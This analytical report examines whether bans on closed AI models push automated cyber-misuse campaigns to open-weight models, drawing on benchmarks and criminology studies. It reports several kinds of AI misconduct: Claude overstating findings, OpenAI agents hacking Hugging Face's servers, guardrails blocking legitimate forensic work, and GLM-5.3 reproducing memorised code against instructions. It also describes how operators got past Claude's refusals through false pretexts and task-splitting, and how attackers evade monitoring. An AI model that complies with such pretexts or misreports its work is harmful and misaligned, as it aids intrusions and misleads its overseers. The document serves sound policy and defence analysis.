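# Displacement of automated misuse campaigns to open-weight and self-hosted models

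## Closed models, open weights and developers' safety frameworks

Companies distribute large AI models in two main ways. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, runs on servers that its developer controls, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model, such as the Chinese models GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, is a file of trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. Displacement occurs when the developer of a closed model shuts out a harmful user, who then continues the misuse with an open-weight model. Concern about displacement centres on automated misuse campaigns, in which AI agents carry out most of the steps against many targets with little human direction.

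### A campaign on a closed model

Anthropic detected one such campaign on its service in mid-September 2025. It judged with high confidence that the group responsible, which it named GTG-1002, was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them.

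The operators had built a harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A harness is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. This one split each intrusion into small technical jobs, handed them to several instances of Claude, and carried the results between sessions over several days. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. According to Anthropic's summary, posted under the same title, humans stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, such as approving the move from scouting a network to attacking it or choosing which data to take. In a worked example in the full report, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

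Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this sort of work. The operators got past the refusals by posing as security staff doing defensive tests and by giving Claude pieces of the job that looked harmless on their own. They could not disguise the sustained activity, which eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved the classifiers that flag malicious cyber activity and began prototyping ways to detect such activity earlier.

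Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's own account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that the report has no indicators of compromise (the technical traces that let other defenders check a claim) and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. MITRE's public catalogue of attacks has an entry for the campaign, but it follows Anthropic's account closely and adds little independent confirmation. Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the volume and pace of requests, which only it can see. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes reported stolen credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

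Even on a sceptical reading of the case, the ban cost the operators their Claude accounts but left them with the harness, which mostly ran ordinary open-source security utilities. Anthropic did not report whether the group connected another model to the same software, and could not have monitored this because it sees only the use of Claude. The design has spread beyond this group. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic reported the same way of operating among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It also noted that public agent frameworks, which anyone can download, now reproduce much of the scaffolding.

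### What a closed developer can do

Refusal training shapes how the model itself responds. Classifiers are separate programs that screen prompts and answers, and developers can choose how to act on the results. With Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic switches some biology questions to a less capable model. Monitoring looks across many requests over time, which matters for a campaign like GTG-1002's, where individual requests revealed little. Developers can also act against the account. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* reproduces the clause under which Anthropic may "throttle, suspend, or terminate" a customer's access.

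With staged access, the developer decides who gets a model before anyone has misused it. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* describes two such programmes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosen restrictions for vetted security professionals. Governments can also restrict access. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most powerful models. Anthropic found it too complicated to screen its users and took both models offline. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. Fable 5 returned to general access on July 1, but Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations. Such an order can work only while the company keeps the models on its own machines.

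Developers lose most of these controls when they release a model's weights for download. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all depend on controlling access to the model, so a developer can no longer apply them to everyone once the weights are public. The developer also can't withdraw the model or repair its safeguards in copies that people already hold. Hadley (2026) makes the same point about recall in *Guardrails Under Test*, since anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and redistribute the file. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but AISI notes that users can often reverse it easily. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, CBS News reported finding more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face,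 the main site for sharing models, under a search term for versions with the refusals removed. Those search results may include many variants of one model, and the count doesn't measure how many people use them or for what.

Open-weight models have uses that closed services cannot match, which is part of why developers keep releasing them. Organisations can run them without sending data to anyone, adapt them, and rely on a version that no supplier will change or retire. After OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable had blocked its reverse engineering as a suspected attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, cited the needs of defenders in a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Chris Thompson, who runs the security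 firm RemoteThreat, told Begeek that inconsistent restrictions on closed models push serious researchers towards models like GLM that they can run locally. Tighter controls can therefore displace legitimate users as well as criminals, so a rise in the use of open-weight models is weak evidence of displaced crime. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026. Most of that period came before the June restrictions, and Dawn also points to the rising price of closed models.

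A banned user may also stay on closed models. *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a reseller that pools accounts carrying free credits and sells access to Claude at 5 to 15% of the official price. Researchers at the security company Okta examined the reseller, which can read its customers' prompts, and a configuration error revealed 872 active users. Others steal access. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on API keys taken from legitimate customers. In both cases the prompts still reach Anthropic, though under someone else's name, so it has some chance of detecting the activity. It would lose that chance if the same person moved to open weights.

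### Where a displaced user can go

Someone who switches to an open-weight model still needs a computer to run it on, and their choice of computer largely determines who else can see what they do with the model.

The easiest option is a hosted open-weight service, where a company runs the model on its own servers and sells or gives away access. Much like a closed developer, that company can log prompts, filter them and close accounts if it chooses to. The laboratory that trained the model can't see how it is used unless it is also the host. Google Cloud describes malware used by APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, that queried a model through Hugging Face's API to generate commands for stealing documents. Such malware stops getting answers if the host cuts off its access, but a host that doesn't care about misuse may not do so. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real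 security emergency*, expects "an economy of harnesses and inference providers" to grow up around attackers (inference is the running of a trained model). If that forecast is right, companies in a position to block attackers would instead be paid to serve them.

An attacker could also use a model running on someone else's server. Many people who run models on their own machines leave them reachable from the internet, often without a password, so strangers can use them at the owner's expense. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, examined who could intervene. If the exposed machine is in a commercial cloud, the provider can disable it. That option often does not exist for machines on home connections and small rented servers, and SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind nearly a fifth of the machines it found. The owner could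 notice the load and block outside access, but may not know the machine is exposed.

Attackers can also install a model on systems they have broken into. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports Google's finding that suspected members of UNC6508, a group with alleged links to China, placed an open-weight model inside compromised cloud environments. This kept the group's prompts away from the monitoring on commercial APIs, as SiliconANGLE also notes. Detection then depended largely on the victims' own cloud security, which had already failed to keep the intruders out.

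When users run a model on their own hardware, which is self-hosting in the strict sense, no outsider can see the prompts or switch the model off remotely. Stopping a campaign is then left to defenders at the target, the police, and the companies that supply its domains, email accounts and payments, as it would be if the campaign involved no AI. Self-hosting requires equipment and skill, which an intelligence service can obtain more easily than a small fraud ring can, so it may be the least common option among ordinary criminals.

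### Thresholds for catastrophe, usage policies for the rest

Developers of closed models use two kinds of document to decide when to apply their controls. One is the safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. Safety frameworks center on thresholds, the levels of capability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or restrict release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development.

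A usage policy governs what customers do. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* bars customers from using agents for phishing, fraud, automated influence operations and the mass creation of accounts to evade detection. Anthropic also added a section on breaking into computers and networks because of the risks of agents, according to its *Usage policy update*, but it still allows security work that the system's owner has agreed to. The developer enforces such rules through the refusals, monitoring and bans already described. A threshold, by contrast, is a judgement about a model, which the developer can make before any customer uses the model.

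Usage policies have covered most fraud, influence work and everyday hacking because the thresholds in safety frameworks are very high. OpenAI reserves its framework for "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and leaves lesser harms to its other safeguards. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses severe harm as its measure. A gang stealing ten million dollars at a time would need tens of thousands of thefts to reach the financial threshold. OpenAI also considers whether a harm is measurable, whether it is new relative to existing tools (a test related to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do), and whether it is immediate or irreversible. Influence operations fit these criteria badly because their effects are slow and hard to measure.

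OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company instead handles it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be changing its approach, and that persuasion might now fall under usage restrictions or become a wider matter for society and regulators.

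Hacking can fall under both usage policies and safety frameworks. A single intrusion breaches the usage policy, while a model that could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets would reach OpenAI's High threshold. Automated campaigns are hard to classify because each theft or break-in may be small and the damage comes from repetition. In practice, developers have dealt with the known cases one account at a time. The misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report, from fake dating apps to state espionage, involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no misuse of its more powerful Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers), and it credits their safeguards for the absence of hacking cases. Whatever the reason, an attacker looking for a substitute would have to match the models people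 have actually misused, which is easier than matching the best closed model.

Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes the strongest position. It endorses a view it attributes to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, that no one can limit AI's offensive hacking abilities to benign users any more. Its reason is that free open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. The more modest displacement claim is that when closed developers refuse, ban or exclude people who run automated misuse campaigns, some of those people will continue on open-weight models, often where no one can monitor them or cut them off. The controls therefore prevent less harm than the developers' records of blocked activity suggest, and the gap grows as open-weight models improve.

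## The displacement argument and the conditions it needs

Tighter controls push harm onto open-weight models only if four conditions hold: attackers choose among models, the controls lower the return attackers get from closed models, a good enough alternative exists, and switching to it takes little effort or money. Any of these conditions can fail, and the consequences depend on which one does.

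Some attackers use the model they know, and when it refuses them they may not realise that another would help. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) raises this when discussing the closely related question of whether a company can weaken its safeguards without adding to total misuse, given that a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. That is possible only if attackers already know about the competitor's model, which Williams and colleagues consider questionable. An attacker might well pick a famous model over a more dangerous but obscure one. When attackers are this poorly informed, controls on the model they know prevent harm instead of displacing it to another model.

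Displacement also depends on the controls working. If attackers can evade them, displacement is low only because the controls prevented little. The operators of GTG-1002, for example, had little reason to go elsewhere while they could still get past Claude's refusals. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safer. They point out that searching for software vulnerabilities is often legitimate, so a developer who can see the activity may still fail to recognise misuse.

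The supply of alternatives depends on the least cautious developer able to build a capable model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that open releases have no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If none of the published models can do the job, attackers must accept the lower return from the closed model or give up.

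Williams and colleagues say that switching costs are probably low in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open one may be relatively expensive because the attacker needs computing power and has to fit the new model into existing software. An attacker whose harness already accepts different models has less to rebuild. Attackers will keep their current model if switching would cost more than it earns them, even if more of their attacks would succeed with another model.

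### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker uses a closed model to run an automated campaign against 1,000 targets, and 10% of unblocked attempts succeed. At first the model's developer blocks 10% of attempts, so 900 go ahead and 90 succeed. The developer then tightens its controls and blocks 70%, so 300 go ahead and 30 succeed. The tighter controls appear to have prevented 60 breaches.

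The attacker could move to an open-weight model that nobody blocks but that succeeds on only 6% of targets. That would give 60 breaches instead of 30, so the attacker switches. The displacement rate is the share of the prevented harm that reappears through other models. Here it is (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 50%.

| Open model's success rate | Breaches it would give | Attacker's choice | Actual breaches | Displacement rate |
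|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | Stays | 30 | 0% |
| 4% | 40 | Switches | 40 | 17% |
| 6% | 60 | Switches | 60 | 50% |
| 9% | 90 | Switches | 90 | 100% |

The open model can be worse than the closed one at its best, as long as it succeeds on more than 3% of all targets, which here is the closed model's success rate after blocking. If it succeeded on more than 9%, it would have been the better choice even before the controls tightened, so a well-informed attacker would already be using it and the controls would make no difference.

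Stricter controls make switching more attractive, but they can still reduce harm. If the developer blocks 90% of attempts, the closed model gives only 10 breaches, so the attacker switches even to the 2% open model, and breaches still fall from 30 to 20. But if the 6% model is available, the attacker has already switched by the time blocking reaches 70%, and raising it to 90% doesn't reduce that attacker's breaches.

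If the hardware and the time spent adapting the harness cost as much as 20 breaches bring in, switching to the 6% model leaves the attacker with the equivalent of 40 breaches, compared with 30 from staying with the closed model. The attacker still switches, so the cost prevents no breaches. If the cost rises to 35 breaches, switching leaves only 25, the attacker stays with the closed model, and displacement falls from 50% to zero. But hardware can be reused. Someone planning two campaigns gains 30 extra breaches from each, and the total of 60 more than covers the 35. One-off costs therefore deter occasional attackers more than people who attack for a living.

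A displacement rate for a whole population would combine people who differ in how easily they can switch. In a hypothetical group of 100 attackers like this one, 40 can switch easily and 60 can't switch at all. Tighter controls would prevent 6,000 breaches if no one switched. The 40 who switch still carry out 1,200 of those breaches, so the displacement rate for the group is 20%.

Skill affects the success rate. The 6% might be the rate for someone who can keep the model running and repair the harness. A novice with the same model might succeed 2% of the time and have no reason to move.

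The risk of getting caught can make an attacker switch to a model that gives fewer breaches. A closed model might give 30 breaches, but its developer keeps records that could identify the attacker. If the attacker values avoiding that risk at 10 breaches, staying is worth only 20. An open model with a 2.5% success rate gives 25 breaches, so the attacker switches and total breaches fall from 30 to 25. Counting the attackers who switch models would therefore overstate displacement in this case.

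All of these figures are based on a fixed 1,000 targets, which may be the least realistic assumption for an automated campaign. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists rate limits among the controls that users bypass when they run a model themselves. An attacker with the 2% model could then match the 6% model's 60 breaches by trying 3,000 targets instead of 1,000. This works only if computing is cheap and suitable targets are plentiful, and each extra attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the campaign.

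### What criminologists have measured

Criminologists have long studied whether offenders who meet a lock, a camera or a police patrol go elsewhere. Hesseling's *Displacement* (1994) reviewed 55 publications that looked for this effect. Of these, 49 evaluated apparently successful prevention measures and six interviewed offenders. Twenty-two of the 55 found no displacement, and six of those 22 found a diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell among places or targets the measure didn't cover. The other 33 found some displacement, usually limited, and none found complete displacement.

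*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) examined 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. Many of the evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement. Of the 572 checks, 146 (26%) found displacement and 152 (27%) found diffusion, where the benefits spread beyond the measure's target (Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, *The Evidence on Displacement*). In the 13 studies with enough data for a comparison, displacement to nearby places was on average smaller than the gain from the measure.

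The 26% is the share of checks that found displacement. It isn't a displacement rate like the one in the worked example, and it doesn't mean that 26% of the prevented crime came back. Reviewers also counted any evidence consistent with displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cautions that many of the studies had designs too weak to support a confident judgement. Some displacement also goes unmeasured, for example when offenders move to internet fraud or to places whose crime figures the researchers can't obtain.

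Nearly half of the 572 checks (272) were for crime moving to other places. Offenders prefer areas they know, so distance from the original spot makes displacement less likely and protects potential victims. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of areas larger than crime hot spots, also found that displacement was uncommon. Distance gives no such protection when anyone can download the model. Only 49 checks were for changes in tactics, the category closest to swapping one model for another, and 11 of them found displacement.

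Familiarity probably matters for software too. Hesseling concluded that offenders are most likely to make the change that takes the least effort, and that changing the time, place or target of a crime usually takes less effort than learning a new method. An attacker who keeps the same harness and replaces only the model has little to learn, so such switches may be more common than the figure for tactics suggests.

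Steering locks are perhaps the closest parallel to controls that cover only some models. New cars in England had to have them from January 1971. The proportion of new cars stolen fell to a third of its previous level, but the risk of theft for older cars without locks almost doubled, and the researchers concluded that displacement had offset the benefit. Cars without locks were eventually scrapped, whereas developers keep releasing new open-weight models.

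Hesseling's review also includes more encouraging evidence about "facilitators", the items an offender needs for a particular crime, which could include an AI model. Six publications on four measures of this kind found no displacement. The measures were helmet laws, identity checks for people paying by cheque, systems for tracing obscene phone calls, and the removal of carbon monoxide from household gas, which reduced suicides. For example, when Germany began fining motorcyclists without helmets in 1980, motorcycle thefts fell, with little sign that thieves had turned to cars or bicycles. But those fines applied to every motorcyclist in the country, while bans by Anthropic and OpenAI leave similar tools untouched, so the steering locks are a better guide.

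Displacement also depends heavily on how committed the offenders are. In London's Finsbury Park, intensive policing and road closures nearly ended street prostitution with very little displacement, because many of the women were only marginally committed to the trade. A similar effort in another part of London displaced it, because the women there were more committed. Drug dealers on two Amsterdam streets responded to enforcement by changing their locations and hours and warning each other by radio. Hesseling notes that other researchers have found drug dealing extremely prone to displacement. Interviews with burglars suggest mixed responses. In one study, 43% of those who had failed to complete a burglary went elsewhere, while 41% gave up, at least temporarily. In a Dutch study, 72% of burglars who had failed to break into a house chose another.

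According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals and people motivated by money are the most likely to look for another opportunity. A fraud ring or a state-backed hacking group fits that description better than someone who tries a harmful prompt out of curiosity. The averages in the two reviews therefore probably understate how often operators of automated campaigns would switch, but they are still evidence against assuming complete displacement by default.

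Diffusion seems less likely to carry over, because it often depends on offenders overestimating how far a measure reaches. One English bus company put real or dummy cameras on five of its 80 double-deckers, and vandalism fell across the whole fleet, partly because children believed most buses had them. Bans on closed models might have a similar effect on users of hosted open-weight services, who can't be sure what the host records, but people who run a model on their own hardware don't have that uncertainty.

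### Marginal risk

Displacement concerns how much harm the controls on closed models prevent when open models are available. Kapoor and colleagues make a related comparison for open models. They measure marginal risk, which is the risk open models add beyond the misuse that closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already allow. A chatbot's answer may be dangerous, but it adds little risk if the attacker could easily have found the same facts on Wikipedia.

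Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk already exists without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given those risks and defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

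They applied this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, from spear-phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They emphasise that this doesn't make the studies wrong, but it does mean the studies can't show on their own that open models have increased the risk to society.

In preliminary analyses, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use open models for the same purpose, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images altered without the subject's consent to be considerable. Users had adapted open image models to depict specific people, which made such images far easier for non-experts to produce than with Photoshop, and the images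 had already harmed real people.

The judgement on vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumption that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools. Google has since reported that hacking groups have used open-weight models, so anyone relying on that judgement now would need to repeat the analysis with current models and cases.

The result also depends heavily on the baseline. In the worked example, suppose the closed developer blocks 70% of attempts and no open model exists, so the attacker achieves 30 breaches. Releasing the 6% open model raises this to 60, a marginal risk of 30 breaches. If the closed developer blocks only 10%, the attacker already achieves 90 and the same release adds nothing. The closed developer's marginal risk likewise depends on the open model. Relaxing its blocking from 70% to 10% adds 60 breaches if no open model exists, 30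 if the 6% model is available, and none if the open model succeeds on 9% of targets. Each developer can therefore cite the other's model as a reason why its own adds little risk.

This is the critics' main worry, and it matters in practice because several developers' safety frameworks allow comparison with competitors. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Against the second baseline, every new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose three more open models follow the 6% model, with success rates of 7%, 8% and 9%. Each adds only 10 breaches, but together they raise the total from 60 to 90. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) contains a similar warning about small increments adding up, and Williams and colleagues call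 this a "boiling frog" effect. They also fear a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone else.

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model of 2025. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that such a test relies on "a moving target". A single comparison before release can also miss the effects of later fine-tuning. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives at all.

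Marginal risk is still a useful concept. Without a baseline, a researcher would blame an open model for every crime committed with it, including those the offender would have committed anyway. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, treats heightened marginal risk as one of the features that make a danger suitable for a safety framework. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk sensible in general and easier to measure than total risk, but they object to using competitors' models as the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risks and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

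### Substitution, growth and combined use

Displacement is only one possible explanation if investigators find more attacks that use open-weight models. It requires substitution, meaning that the attackers would have used a closed model if its controls had been looser. Misuse of open-weight models can also grow because the models improve, become cheaper to run or attract people who never used a closed one. The worked example could include a second attacker who has never had an account with a closed developer and causes 60 breaches with the open model. Those breaches are part of the open model's marginal risk if the attacker had no other way to achieve them. They don't count toward the displacement rate, because controls on closed models would never have prevented them.

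After police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street-corner marijuana market, they heard claims that it had moved to another corner nearby. Officers found that the dealers there sold heroin, that none of them had come from the marijuana market, and that the heroin market was older. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* attributes the claims to selective perception, since complaints about the marijuana market had drawn attention to other drug dealing. Security companies could similarly mistake existing use of open-weight models in attacks for displacement if they started looking for it only after a well-publicised ban or release.

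Good evidence of substitution would show the same operators moving from a closed model to an open one, or open-weight misuse rising after controls tightened, specifically among the kinds of attacker those controls affected. Hesseling warns that researchers will overestimate displacement if they ignore changes in the number of offenders, the available opportunities and the general trend in crime. With open-weight models, researchers could also underestimate it. De Gregorio notes that investigators have difficulty tracing malicious activity to a particular open-weight model because users can run it without leaving a record and disable any watermark.

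Attackers can also use closed and open-weight models together. Williams and colleagues think a second risky model would probably give attackers some additional benefit, since different models have different strengths. In the worked example, the attacker could keep the closed model for the 300 attempts that get through and try the 6% open model on the 700 targets where the developer blocked the attempt. This adds 42 breaches, for a total of 72, and raises displacement from 50% to 70%. Even the 2% model, which was too weak to be worth switching to, adds 14 breaches and brings back 23% of the prevented harm.

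Combined use leaves part of the campaign on the closed developer's servers, where the developer may still detect it and ban the account. After a ban, the attacker would have to use the open model for all 1,000 targets. If the open model breaches 6% of targets, the ban would reduce breaches from 72 to 60. If it breaches 2%, the ban would reduce them from 44 to 20.

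## Controlled tests of capability, safeguards and cost

In the worked example, the attacker switched to an open-weight model once it would breach more targets than the closed model did after blocking. Researchers can rarely observe these success rates in real campaigns, but they can roughly estimate them by giving open-weight and closed models the same hacking tasks, under the same limits, and counting how many each model completes. They can also record which tasks each model refuses and what each attempt costs.

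### The British study of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI published measurements of capability lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well on the same tests. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and V4-Pro, from DeepSeek, because each may have been the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

The first set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a program, attacking a website, breaking encryption, or working out what software does without seeing its source code. AISI graded the tasks by the human experience they usually require. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Every model got five attempts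 at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word).

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty, although the eight expert-level tasks are few for comparing models. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI used only 70 of its 96 tasks to make these historical comparisons possible. When it ran the full set with 20 times as many tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

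The second set used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI reported one in detail, The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and works through 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

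GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the strongest closed model even at the time. AISI's overall figure of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore describes the best open-weight model of the time, and V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the newest closed models in AISI's charts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the range.

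Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. In a hypothetical attack that requires 32 correct steps in a row with no retries, a model that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish 19% of its runs, and one that succeeds at 90% would finish about 3%. Real agents can retry, but they also have to keep track of what they have found, follow a plan and notice when it has failed. AISI couldn't tell whether the models stalled because a particular step was technically too hard or because they couldn't sustain such a long operation.

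AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one because it comes from a small number of ranges, while the narrow suite has dozens of separate tasks. A single hard step in a range can also stop a model that might have completed every step after it. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has probably done less than half the work.

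### Finding flaws, exploiting them and completing attacks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart in the US government, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. Across all subjects, including mathematics, science and programming, its nearest match was GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a general lag of six months. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites older estimates of the general lag, from Ben Cottier of the research institute Epoch AI and others, of 6 to 12 months.

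A lag of a few months can still leave a wide gap, because closed models improved sharply in spring 2026. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how powerful an exploit (a program that uses a flaw to attack) a model can build for each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its four-month result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

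Open-weight models are nearer to closed models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading US models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. This is compatible with CAISI's results, because an exploit requires getting past the protections around a mistake in code as well as recognising it.

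*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the benchmark's top level, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models.

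Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven runs. A downloadable model can therefore sometimes carry out the whole simulated attack. Ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often an attacker could expect Kimi K3 to finish, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate below 1% or above 40%.

The security company Irregular found a similar progression. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model did best on short technical tasks and solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the first CyScenarioBench solution by an open-weight model that Irregular had tested. Kimi K3 still solved nothing on Irregular's hardest suite, which requires original research on real software. Irregular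 thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with working reliably and efficiently through a long operation. This supports but doesn't prove the view that a lack of endurance held GLM-5.2 back in AISI's range.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks of further safety work. The company's model page, *GLM-5.3*, claims 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It claims 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score but well short of GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.5%. On ExploitGym, which has 869 tasks with time limits, Z.ai says its model completed 130 tasks in six hours, against 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Baptista and Chen, reporting Z.ai's figures for Reuters, give 247 for Mythos 5.

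These are a developer's claims about its own product. Z.ai's notes on ExploitBench describe only how it ran GLM-5.3, so the other scores in that row may come from different set-ups. CyberGym may also overstate the model's usefulness to an attacker. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* explains that a model passes a CyberGym task by reproducing a known flaw from the source code and a description. Searching for unknown flaws takes far more sifting. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the benchmark's paper, in which manual checks of 759 program crashes confirmed nine new vulnerabilities.

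Independent testing supports some of Z.ai's claims. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 CyScenarioBench attacks. It completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular separately planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code memorised in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and GLM-5.3 kept reproducing such code even when instructed not to. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so this may not much change the lag between open-weight and closed models. But it means that tests built on public code can overstate how well any model would do on unfamiliar software.

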